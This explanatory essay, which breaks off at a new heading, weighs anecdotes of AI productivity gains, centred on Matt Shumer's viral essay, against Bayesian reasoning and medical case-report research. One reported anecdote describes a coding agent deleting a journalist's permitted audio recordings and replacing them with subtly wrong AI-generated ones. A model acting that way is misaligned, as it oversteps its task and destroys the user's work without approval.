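# Anecdotal reports of AI gains as evidence for how fast organisations will change

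## What do first-hand reports of AI gains claim?

Anecdotal reports of AI gains are people's accounts of what artificial intelligence did for them at work. They might say that it wrote a program while they were out, that it checked a contract, or that an analysis took an hour instead of the three days they had expected. An anecdote here is a report of one or a few experiences that nobody collected under a plan made beforehand. A testimonial is an anecdote in which the author vouches for a result from their own work. Investors, managers and columnists use such reports to support timeline claims, which are statements that a named capability or change will arrive by or around a stated date. Often the change is organisational, meaning a measurable difference in a firm's or public body's output, staffing, costs or division of work.

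Matt Shumer wrote the best-known report of this kind. He is co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes the writing assistant HyperWrite, and he invests in other AI companies. On 10 February 2026 he posted "Something Big Is Happening", an essay of nearly 5,000 words, on X. Fortune ran a shortened version the next day. By 13 February it had more than 80 million views on X, according to @IT's *「今は嵐の前の静けさ」AI開発者が放つ警告*, a summary on a Japanese technology site. But very few people had got through the whole essay, according to Om Malik's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026). Malik himself started and stopped a dozen times.

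### What Shumer says happened to him

In the Fortune version of *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) writes that he is "no longer needed for the actual technical work" of his job. He says he describes the app he wants in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and returns to finished work that is better than he would have done himself. The AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, then opens the app, tests its buttons and features, and revises whatever falls short before handing it over. When he tries the app, "it's usually perfect". A couple of months earlier, he was still guiding the model and making edits.

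He credits OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both released on 5 February 2026. GPT-5.3 Codex shook him more. In a passage that Fortune cut but *AI and taste* (2026) quotes, Shumer says the model made intelligent decisions and had something that felt like judgment, or taste. He had early access to it, according to TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of an interview he gave that week. He gave it a full specification and told it to deploy the result without checking back, which it did. Apart from that early access, the model had been out for five days when he posted. That is long enough to see whether an app opens and its buttons work, but too short to learn whether the code will still be easy to change after half a year of use.

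Shumer's essay opens in February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stockpiling toilet paper looked odd. About three weeks later, the whole world had changed. Shumer places AI in the same "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. The comparison implies that AI will bring change at a similar speed, which Pavón disputed in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*. He argued that a virus spreads whatever institutions do, while AI reaches workplaces through markets, regulation, procurement cycles, liability rules and organisational inertia. Shumer partly concedes this later in the essay, listing licensed accountability and heavy regulation among the things that will slow adoption. Covid is also an example whose outcome is already known, and many other alarms that seemed overblown turned out to be so.

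Some of his dates are his own and others come from people he cites. He writes that the capability for massive disruption could exist by the end of 2026, though it will take time to spread through the economy, and that he knows the next two to five years will be disorienting. He also tells readers that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, they can be almost certain it will do it near perfectly in six months. He reports that the people building these systems expect other professions to go through what programmers have gone through within one to five years. He also cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who predicts that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the same period. According to @IT's summary, the full version adds that Amodei expects models far more intelligent than most people at nearly every task to arrive in 2026 or 2027. It also cites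 a trend from METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do unaided, in which the length of task a model can complete has reached about five hours and doubles roughly every seven months.

### Six claims in one argument

Between Shumer's Monday and the future of law firms lie several steps, and the essay runs them together. Taken apart, they are these:

1. It happened to me.
2. The system can do this.
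3. It does so reliably.
4. It will do so in other people's work.
5. Progress will continue at this pace.
6. Organisations will therefore change by a given date.

Shumer directly witnessed part of the first claim, since he asked for an app and got one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the essay a masterpiece of hype in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, but he also offers some corroboration. He quotes a friend, a skilled programmer, who recognised the experience and said that you really can now give the system a description, let it work and sometimes get the right answer.

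The first claim also compares work done with AI to work done without it, and Shumer's report is weaker evidence for that comparison. He didn't also do the work without AI, so he can only estimate how much faster or better AI made it. The usual measure of speed is speed uplift, the time a set of tasks takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Shumer imagines an employee who tells a meeting that an analysis took an hour instead of three days. With eight-hour days that is an uplift of 24, but the three days are an estimate, since the employee did the analysis only once. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which people or tasks get AI, then comparing them with the rest. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, cites a trial that METR published in 2025, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer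 with AI tools. Their uplift was 1 divided by 1.19, or about 0.84. The trial predates the models Shumer was using, so it cannot show how much time he saved on his Monday, but it did measure how long work took without AI for the people and tasks it covered.

Testimonials are strongest as evidence for the second claim, which concerns capability. Capability is what a system can do at least sometimes, under favourable conditions, so one genuine success proves it. Shumer's testimonial is weaker because the app in his main example is unnamed and its code is unpublished, so nobody else can judge how hard the task was or how good the result was.

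The third claim is about reliability, meaning how consistently a system does a task correctly across repeated attempts and ordinary conditions. Supporting it requires a count of attempts, including failures, but Shumer only says "usually". He also describes several levels of reliability: work that needs no corrections, an app that is usually perfect, and, in his advice to readers, a first attempt that might not be perfect, after which they should rephrase, add context and try again. The last sounds like most people's experience of AI. Marcus criticises this claim most strongly. He writes that Shumer offers no data to show that the latest systems can write whole complex apps without errors, and passes over the security of the code they produce. Marcus also says that no system can do, without error, every five-hour task that humans can do. That is a rather high bar, since no human can either,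 but his complaint about missing data doesn't depend on it.

### The time horizon and what it leaves out

Marcus also objects that Shumer uses METR's trend without mentioning the 50% success rate behind it. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It does not measure how long the model works. A model with a five-hour 50% horizon fails about half the time on tasks of that length, so one cannot rely on it to complete any five-hour job.

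METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, describes the best models of that spring as capable of some tasks that take experts hours, but reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes. By May 2026, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure. A 50% time horizon of 16 hours still means that a model is expected to succeed on only about half of tasks that long.

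Shumer's own experience gives little support to the fourth claim, that such gains will carry over to other people's work. He builds new software for himself and is the one who judges whether it is good. For law, he relies on a secondhand testimonial from the managing partner of a large firm, who told him that AI is like having a team of associates on call and that it gets noticeably better every couple of months. Another lawyer, a friend, keeps finding reasons why AI won't work at his firm. Shumer treats those reasons as reluctance, but they might be evidence against this claim.

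Fortune's reply to the essay raised a more general reason to doubt the transfer. According to the summary in AllMind AI's *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, it objected that most work lacks anything like a unit test, a small automatic check that a piece of code gives the right answer. A coding agent (a model that can run programs and act over many steps) can run such tests and try again until they pass, but there is no similar test for whether a legal brief is sound. On GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, human experts grading the output agreed with each other only about 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them about 66% of the time. METR's tasks also favour work that can be checked automatically. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real jobs: a computer can score all of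 them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few carry a penalty for mistakes.

For the fifth claim, Shumer's testimony supplies two points in time, a couple of months ago and now. The METR series is much better evidence. The peer-reviewed paper behind it, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reports a doubling about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. If the results generalise to real-world software work, the paper's extrapolation is that within five years AI systems will automate many software tasks that now take a human a month. Retellings tend to omit this condition. The blog post *measuring is not enough anymore* quotes Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia, who in January 2026 extended the curve to agents that work "reliably" on tasks of a full day by 2028, a full year by 2034 and a century by 2037. The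 quoted passage includes neither the condition nor a success rate.

Better evidence on pace appeared later in 2026, but the findings differ. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. It found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looked at data from OpenAI and Google on real tasks inside those companies and found horizons far shorter than the benchmark trend implies, with the gap widening. Both could be right, because progress on a capability index can speed up while messy everyday work lags behind it.

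The sixth claim matters most to managers and ministers, and it is the one for which a personal account provides the least evidence. Better evidence would come from firms' output, employment and costs. Olson found no concrete evidence in the 4,783-word essay that millions of professionals will soon lose their jobs, and called the essay "more testimony than evidence". Shumer does cite one economic fact, that software companies lost $1 trillion in market value within a week. But if investors sold because of stories about AI, as Olson thinks, the fall in prices is not independent evidence for those stories.

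The sixth claim can hold even if some of the other five fail, because organisations can change when their leaders believe a testimonial, whether or not the system is reliable. Olson cites a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, many of whom had already cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do later. Only 2% attributed their job cuts to AI already in use.

### Demonstrations, executives and failure stories

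Testimonials like Shumer's are common among programmers. Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that human-level AI was a decade away, then tried new coding agents that December and described an earthquake in his profession. Other material with different strengths circulates alongside such accounts, often under the same headlines.

A demonstration shows an AI system completing a task, usually one chosen by the presenter. Unlike a testimonial, it lets viewers see the system do the task, but they don't see the tasks the presenter left out or the earlier takes. A staged demonstration can therefore prove that a system is capable of a task without showing how reliably it performs it.

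Executives mostly predict timelines without citing any particular experience. Examples are Amodei's one to five years and the remark by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, that "most if not all" professional tasks would be automated within 18 months. Olson dates Suleyman's remark to the same week as the essay. Executives may have seen systems the public has not, but they also sell AI systems, and a reader cannot tell from a date alone whether it reflects inside knowledge or salesmanship.

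Sceptics have their own anecdotes. Marcus repeats one from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found the coding agent Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted the recordings of English sounds she had obtained permission to use in an app and replaced them with AI-generated ones, all subtly wrong. The journalist Evan Ratliff told Scientific American about AI agents that supervised a human employee and might ask for something one day and have no memory of it the next. These stories should be treated the same way as Shumer's. They show that AI can fail, which refutes any claim that it always succeeds, but they are little evidence of how often it fails. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes a post in which the software engineer Harry Khachatrian declared that AI "can't do any of what's described here". He overreached in the other direction, because his own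 disappointments do not disprove someone else's success.

Shumer answers failure stories by saying that people judge AI by old models or by the free version, which he puts more than a year behind. He is right that a report without the model's name and date is hard to use. But he also says that anyone who still doubts the progress has not used current models, has an incentive to play it down, or is relying on experience from 2024. These explanations do not account for Piper, whom Marcus describes as often optimistic about AI and who published her complaint only weeks before the essay.

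### Accepting the capability, disputing the rest

Some critics agreed with Shumer on a good deal. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing he got right*, Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026) accept that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but they reject his tone and conclusions. Shumer writes that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future, but also that he builds whole apps from a few sentences. Chilson and Frazier think the second observation undermines the first, because anybody could type those sentences, and they see the technology more as giving power to ordinary people. They worry that fear will push legislators to clamp down. As evidence they offer a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness, a journalist who saves ten hours of work with ChatGPT, and several more success stories. The disagreement is over what to make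 of AI's abilities, and neither side's anecdotes can settle it, because both sides chose their cases to make a point.

When critics called the essay "AI-generated word salad", Megan McArdle of the Washington Post replied, in a post that Mediaite reproduces, that if word salad can persuade so many people that AI will be the biggest disruption since fire, the critics should raise their estimate of how disruptive AI will be. She has a point about capability, because a text written with AI help did move a very large audience. But Shumer also worked hard on it. According to TBPN Digest, he fed years of AI research essays to Anthropic's Claude, talked through his views aloud for an hour, went back and forth for hours, wrote the first draft himself and then returned to the model for critique and wording. This supports a claim about speed or quality with a human in charge, and it looks rather unlike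 the four hours away from the computer that the essay describes.

Others questioned Shumer's motives. Tim Rice of the Daily Wire mocked him for telling everyone to pay for AI tools when he sells them, and Marcus recalled that others could not reproduce the advertised results of an earlier Shumer model. An interest in the conclusion is a reason to want more corroboration, but it doesn't show whether the app worked.

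### A case for preparing is not a forecast

Shumer responded to the uproar with a follow-up that was milder than the essay, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*. He wrote that he had not meant to scare people, that a very weird new world may or may not be coming, and that people have a right to know if there is even a small chance that things go as he expects. Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* quotes him telling Business Insider that people deserve to know and have time to prepare "even if there is a 20% chance of this happening." He had wanted to reach readers like his father, a lawyer a few years from retirement.

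This is a sound argument for precaution, and it depends very little on the testimony. Suppose preparing costs a worker the equivalent of $2,000 in money and time and would spare her a loss of $20,000 if the disruption came. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of disruption is above 10% (2,000 divided by 20,000). She should prepare whether the chance is 20% or 60%, so her decision reveals almost nothing about which forecast is right. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, read the essay as a case for precaution and advised clients to treat it as a "readiness drill".

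A forecast needs an event, a date and a probability. Shumer's 20% is hard to read as a forecast because he does not define "this" or give a date, and because he offers 20% as a number that would be enough, without saying it is his estimate. If it were his estimate, he would be giving an 80% chance that "this" does not happen, which fits badly with his statement in the same essay that he knows what is coming.

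The difference matters when preparation is expensive. Shumer's cheaper advice (a $20 subscription, some savings, less new debt) is reasonable under almost any forecast. Replacing staff is reasonable only if the forecast is very likely to be right, because a mistake would do a lot of damage. Klarna, a Swedish financial technology company, moved to replace 700 customer service workers with AI and, as Olson recounts, had to hire people again in 2025 after the quality of its service declined.

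## How much should one report change a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster has estimated the probability of an event happening by a certain date, and then reads a new report of what AI did for somebody at work. How much she should change her estimate depends partly on how the report reached her, since people post their successes more readily than their failures. To set this bias aside, assume that the report is true and that its author was picked at random from everyone who tried the same thing. Few real reports are this good, so the resulting change is close to the largest that one report can justify.

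Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose a manager wonders whether a coding agent can move her company's records to a new database. She assumes the agent is either good at such jobs, succeeding on 80% of attempts, or poor at them, succeeding on 5%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it is good, so her odds are 1 to 4. Then she learns that one attempt, picked at random, succeeded. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 5%, which is 16. Multiplying her odds by 16 gives new odds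 of 4 to 1, so the probability she assigns to the agent being good rises from 20% to 80%.

That is a big change for one report. A report of failure would have had a likelihood ratio of 20% divided by 95%, or about 0.21, and would have lowered her odds from 1:4 to 1:19, a probability of 5%. If she heard of one success and one failure, she would end up at about 46%.

The likelihood ratio of 16 depends on the two possibilities she chose as well as on the report. Suppose the job is easy enough that even a poor agent would succeed on 40% of attempts. The ratio is then only 2, and the same success raises her estimate from 20% to 33%. An enthusiast and a sceptic can therefore read the same testimonial, do the arithmetic correctly, and still disagree about how much it matters, because they disagree about how often a mediocre system would have done the same thing. Readers cannot estimate that for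 Shumer's unnamed app.

### Possibility, success rate and pace

By Bayes' rule, one genuine success is enough to prove a capability, however confident anyone was beforehand that the agent lacked it. If an agent cannot do a task, a true report that it did the task has zero probability.

The same report is much weaker evidence of a success rate. A reader who has no idea how often the agent succeeds might start by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After one success, her best estimate rises from 50% to 67%, but her 95% range still runs from 16% to 99%. Her probability that the agent succeeds more than nine times in ten rises from 10% to 19%. A success is only 1.8 times as probable from an agent that succeeds 90% of the time as from one that succeeds 50% of the time. Ten successes in ten independent attempts would raise that likelihood ratio to about 357, but somebody would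 have to count the attempts.

One report is almost no evidence about the pace of progress. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of attempts at some task today. If progress has been slow, they succeeded on 50% a year ago, and if it has been fast, they succeeded on 10%. The probability of a success today is 60% in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a reported success doesn't change the odds. To learn about pace, the reader needs a comparable observation from another date. If she also knows that one attempt a year ago failed, the probability of both results is 30% under slow progress (50% times 60%) and 54% under fast progress (90% times 60%), a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. Projecting that pace into the future requires assuming that it will continue, which neither observation supports.

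Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read weblog, has compared AI models over time both from his own impressions and by repeating a fixed test. In January 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 felt to him like an inflection point, after which many harder coding problems became solvable. That comparison relied on his impressions. He also asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG (an image written as code). Because the request stays the same, drawings from different months are comparable, although the task is unlike most people's daily work. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), Willison counted five changes during November 2025 in which model people considered best, and added that this depended mostly on "vibes".

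### Four tests for a single case

Readers of a testimonial rarely have figures like 80% and 5%. Political scientists have the same difficulty when explaining a single war or election, and some use process tracing, which means looking within one case for evidence that would distinguish between explanations. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests, building on earlier work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens a claim and how much failing weakens it. The likelihood ratios in this table are invented to show how each test fits Bayes' rule.

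| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Ratio on passing | Ratio on failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | Still in the running | Eliminated | 2 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less plausible | 60 | 0.7 |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and rivals eliminated | Eliminated | 99 | 0.01 |

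A managing partner's remark to Shumer that AI was like having a team of associates on call is weak evidence that AI really does associates' work at large firms. We would expect partners to make such remarks if it did, but we would also expect them fairly often if AI only wrote drafts good enough to impress a partner and somebody else had to check them.

The examples of the other three tests all come from one unusually well documented report. In *Claude's Cycles* (2026), Don Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote the standard reference work *The Art of Computer Programming*, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The problem concerns a cube of points with m points along each edge. From every point, one-way arrows lead to the next point in each of three directions, wrapping round at the edges. The task is to find a general method,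 for every m above 2, of constructing three round trips that each visit every point once and together use every arrow exactly once. Knuth had solved it for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found answers for each m from 4 to 16. Stappers then gave the problem to Claude. About an hour later, on its 31st exploration, Claude produced a program that worked for the odd values of m it tried.

Stappers ran the program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and it was right all 50 times. This was a hoop test of the claim that the method works for all odd m. A wrong answer would have refuted the claim, but passing did not prove it, because the method could still fail for a larger m.

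For the narrower claim that the program solves m = 5, the same check was doubly decisive, because a result either way would settle whether the claim is true. A computer can verify that each trip visits all 125 points and that the trips together use each of the 375 arrows once.

The report as a whole is close to conclusive evidence that Claude can find mathematics nobody has published. The main rival explanation is that Claude had learned the answer from its training data. Knuth was writing a reference work on such cycles and knew of no solution, and the related paper that a reader later found doesn't contain one. So that explanation is improbable, though not excluded. A failure would have been much weaker evidence against this ability, since a system that sometimes solves open problems will also fail at many of them.

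Knuth then proved by hand that the method works for all odd m, and Kim Morrison translated his proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. That settled the matter for odd m, but few claims about work can be settled in a similar way. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on methods for evaluating projects and policies, doubly decisive evidence is rarely available. Collier also warns against applying the four categories rigidly, because the right one depends on what the researcher already knows and how she words the claim. In a 2019 addendum, he recommends Bayesian versions of the method, which replace the yes-or-no categories with degrees.

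Even a report this good doesn't establish the success rate. Stappers asked Claude to continue with even values of m, but it got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its own test programs correctly. Claude therefore succeeded on one half of the problem and failed on the other. A reader who initially considered every success rate equally likely, and treated the halves as independent attempts, would have a 95% range from 9% to 91%. Stappers had also restarted Claude several times after errors and kept reminding it to record its progress, so this would be the success rate of Claude supervised by an attentive mathematician.

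### What doctors have learned from single cases

Doctors often discover a drug's side effects through individual patients, so medicine has decades of experience with this kind of evidence. In a review of one year's literature on adverse drug reactions, about a third of the 3,252 publications were anecdotal reports (Aronson, 2003, *Anecdotes as evidence*). Researchers have studied when one such report is enough, and have checked how many reports turned out to be right.

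Some reports need no confirmation at all. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, identify four kinds:

- The drug, or a substance the body makes from it, forms the damaged tissue or deposit. An example is a urinary stone made almost entirely of the drug triamterene.
- The location or pattern of an injury points to the drug, as when aspirin held in the mouth causes an ulcer there.
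- A physical or chemical test on the patient reproduces the harm, with suitable controls.
- The patient catches an infection from an organism that laboratory tests also find in the product.

Aronson and Hauben compare these definitive cases to crimes in which the police catch the suspect red-handed, see him commit the crime, reconstruct the scene so that only he could have done it, or find his DNA everywhere. They also warn that a drug may be an innocent bystander. If triamterene makes up only a small part of a stone, for example, it may have settled on a stone that was already forming. Even a definitive case shows only that the drug harmed that patient, and finding out how often it does so takes separate data.

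A different route to certainty is an effect too large for chance or bias to explain. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, begin with a child who had a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss": somebody closes the clear nostril while the mother blows into the child's mouth. The bead came out in under ten seconds. To measure the effect, Glasziou and colleagues divide the rate of success with treatment by the rate without it. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, that makes 720 periods of ten seconds without success. They count half a success in those periods to avoid dividing by zero, and get

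rate ratio = (1/1) ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440

If the kiss did nothing, the chance of the bead coming out in that period would be about 1 in 720. A suggested rule of thumb is that an effect is very likely real if the ratio is above ten and chance alone would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time. The method works best for stable conditions, like a stuck bead or a birthmark, and badly for those that come and go, like asthma or migraine. It is also unsuited to modest effects. Doctors once drew the wrong conclusions about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene from non-randomised evidence, in which the apparent effects were only about twofold.

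The bead case was enough to show that the technique can work, but not to estimate how often it does. For that, Glasziou and colleagues used a series of 19 children, and it worked for 15 of them.

*Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) followed up, 18 years later, the first reports that four leading medical journals published in 1963. Of 47 anecdotal reports, 28 had been convincing from the start. Some described an immediate collapse or an injury exactly where the drug went in. In others, the reaction came back when the doctor gave the drug again, or it followed from the drug's known effects. The other 19 needed confirmation, and only seven had received it by 1982.

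Overall, 35 of the 47 reports (74%) were right, but the figure was 37% for the 19 that were not convincing when they appeared. Readers in 1963 could have told the convincing reports from the unconvincing ones from the reports alone, so Venning advised regulators to sort reports by quality before acting on them.

Repeated reports strengthened the evidence only when the event was rare. Five patients developed Fanconi syndrome after taking degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic. Venning thought these cases left no reasonable doubt that the drug was the cause, since hardly anybody gets the syndrome otherwise. Further anecdotes about women losing hair on the contraceptive pill proved nothing, because many women lose hair anyway. Stories about finishing a project early with AI are more like the hair loss reports. People finished projects early before AI existed, so a large number of these stories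 is weaker evidence than it seems.

Later follow-ups confirmed even fewer reports, largely because nobody had checked most of them. *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Loke, Price and colleagues, 2006) traced 63 suspected reactions that five journals had reported in 1997. By 2003, researchers had not evaluated 52 of them further, and controlled studies supported only three. Most of the other 60 were still as uncertain as when they were published, so they can't all be counted as false alarms.

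### A year's work in an hour

In January 2026 Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, posted that her team had been trying since the previous year to build distributed agent orchestrators, which are systems for coordinating several AI agents. She wrote that she described the problem to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and "it generated what we built last year in an hour". Willison (2026) reproduced her post and her later qualifications. Her prompt was three paragraphs long and contained no confidential details. The result was a "toy version" that built on some existing ideas, and she was still improving it.

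A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the ratio of a year to an hour is about 2,000. That is far above the threshold of ten that Glasziou and colleagues propose, but the comparison does not meet their other conditions. For example, Dogan compares a toy version with whatever her team had built in a year, whereas success with the bead meant the same thing before and after the treatment.

Conditions also changed during the year. Nothing that happened while the child sat waiting made the bead easier to remove, but Dogan's team spent its year exploring options, and by the end she knew a great deal about the problem. According to The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team spent a year on* (2026), the team had tried various approaches without agreeing on one. Dogan later explained that it had become trivial to take one's knowledge and build the thing again.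 Her claim is about rebuilding, and it leaves out the time it takes to acquire the knowledge.

A fairer comparison would be with the time she would have needed to write the same toy version by hand from the same three paragraphs, which nobody measured. If that was 80 hours, the ratio is 80 and the effect is dramatic, but if it was 8 hours, the ratio is only 8, which is below the threshold. Time spent on revision also counts, so an 80-hour job that took one hour to generate and nine hours to revise would have a ratio of 8 too.

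Knuth's problem meets these conditions much better. He and Claude were both looking for the same thing, a general method that either works or doesn't, and Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's own wording. If Knuth had spent only 20 hours on it without success, the same formula would give a ratio of 40.

Dogan's report is good evidence for a more modest claim, that in early 2026 Claude Code could turn a short description into a working toy version of a complicated system in about an hour. Aronson and Hauben compare this kind of direct observation to seeing a suspect commit a crime. Dogan is an expert on the problem, watched the agent produce the system, and was able to judge it, so a reader who believes her should accept the claim.

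The report barely supports the larger claim, that such agents cut whole projects from a year to an hour. Suppose an expert would have a 90% chance of getting a good toy version in an hour if the larger claim is true. The chance might still be 80% if agents are only quick at writing up designs that people have already worked out. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so someone who gave the larger claim a 10% probability should now give it 11%.

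### Why it is a mistake to dismiss anecdotes

A single anecdote can still refute a belief about what AI cannot do, so the common reply that it is "just an anecdote" is not justified. Anyone who believed that a language model could not solve a problem that had held up Knuth for weeks had to give up that belief after one case. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

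Anecdotes also arrive long before better evidence. One of Venning's 19 unconvincing reports from 1963 linked the contraceptive pill to heart attacks. A study verified the link seven years later, and controlled studies took 13 years to win general acceptance. During that time, the anecdote was the main warning doctors had.

With AI, the results of a careful study may be out of date by the time they appear. Claude Opus 4.6 had been available for three weeks when it solved Knuth's problem for odd m. Within about a week, one of Knuth's correspondents had used GPT-5.3 Codex to write a program that handled even m from 8 upwards, and the newly released GPT-5.4 Pro to write a 14-page proof that the program was correct. A randomised trial that takes a year to run and publish will have tested models that many people no longer use. It can still measure something that no anecdote can, but a reader who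 accepts only trials will always learn about changes late.

Loke and colleagues concluded from their own figures that published case reports are of limited value. Russmann (2006) replied in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do* that they were judging the reports by the wrong standard. A case report is an early signal that takes little effort to produce, and the fair question is whether most important reactions first come to light that way. Russmann seems right about what the reports are for. But a signal doesn't do much good if nobody follows it up, and both he and Loke's group wanted more effort to go into checking.

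Regulators have long acted on such signals. Case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of the 462 drug withdrawals that *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* examined, though their role has shrunk since 2000. Most responses are much milder than a withdrawal. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) looked at 413 signals that the US Food and Drug Administration had resolved from its reporting system, and 319 of them led to a change in the drug's label. The study found relevant published research for 57 signals, and that research supported the agency's action for only 17. A new line on a label is easy to add and remove, so it needs much less evidence than a ban. An employer who reads Dogan's post could likewise spend an afternoon giving Claude Code a problem that her own staff know well, as Dogan recommended to sceptics.

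## Which reports reach the public?

The calculations so far assumed that the report's author was picked at random from everyone who tried the same thing. Real reports reach readers only after a series of choices. Somebody decides to try the tool, picks a task, makes one attempt or many, and decides whether to post the result. Other people share the post or ignore it, and journalists repeat a few of the posts that spread. Any of these choices can cause selection bias, which is error that arises when the cases people see differ systematically from the cases they want to know about.

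Jaana Dogan, who posted about an hour with Claude Code, is an experienced engineer and better than most people at describing a system to a coding agent. She also chose a problem that her team knew well. Readers don't know how many other problems she had given to such agents, or how many engineers elsewhere tried something similar that week and got nothing worth posting. None of this makes her report less true, but it does make it a poor guide to what the next engineer should expect.

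### More users, more striking posts

A simple formula shows how these choices combine:

expected striking posts = attempts × chance of a striking success × chance of posting

Suppose people give an agent 100,000 large tasks. One task in 10,000 goes well enough to amaze a reader, and one in ten of the people who get such a result posts about it. That makes ten amazing results and one post. If the number of tasks grows to a million, the same rates give 100 amazing results and ten posts. The agent is no better than before, but anyone who follows the subject online now sees ten times as many amazing stories and may well conclude that it has improved.

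The formula can also be used to work backwards from the number of posts. If striking posts increase tenfold while attempts increase fourfold, the product of the other two terms has grown 2.5-fold. Some of that growth may be real progress, and some may come from people being more willing to post, plausibly because Shumer's essay spread so widely. An AI company that logs its users' requests could estimate the number of attempts, but readers usually can't.

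More attempts also make each story weaker as evidence. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares a weak system, which succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, with a strong one, which succeeds once in 100.

| Attempts | Chance that someone succeeds with the weak system | Chance that someone succeeds with the strong system | Likelihood ratio |
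|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 64 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 |

If there was only one attempt and it succeeded, that is strong evidence that the system is the strong one. With 100,000 attempts, somebody would almost certainly have succeeded with either system, so a reader can't tell them apart just from hearing that somebody did. The number of successes would be more informative, since the weak system would produce about ten in 100,000 attempts and the strong one about 1,000. But to interpret that number, a reader also needs the denominator (all attempts, including failed and unreported ones).

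### The best of many results

Most work with AI turns out somewhat better or worse than usual, rather than simply succeeding or failing, and people talk about the best cases. The more cases there are, the further the best one tends to be above the mean. The standard deviation measures how widely results vary. If they follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The best of 1,000 results is then expected to be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000,000 about 4.9.

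Suppose AI saves its users 10% of their time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. About a quarter of users then lose time. Among 1,000 users, the one who gains most can expect to save about 58%, which means working 2.4 times as fast. Among a million, the one who gains most can expect to save about 84% and work about six times as fast. The most impressive testimonial therefore becomes more impressive as the number of users grows, even if the average saving stays at 10%.

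Part of a spectacular result is luck, and part may be error, for example if the person badly overestimates how long the job would have taken by hand. The same person should therefore expect a less spectacular result next time. Even a single user can make gains look larger than they usually are by making many attempts and reporting the best.

### How mathematicians count attempts

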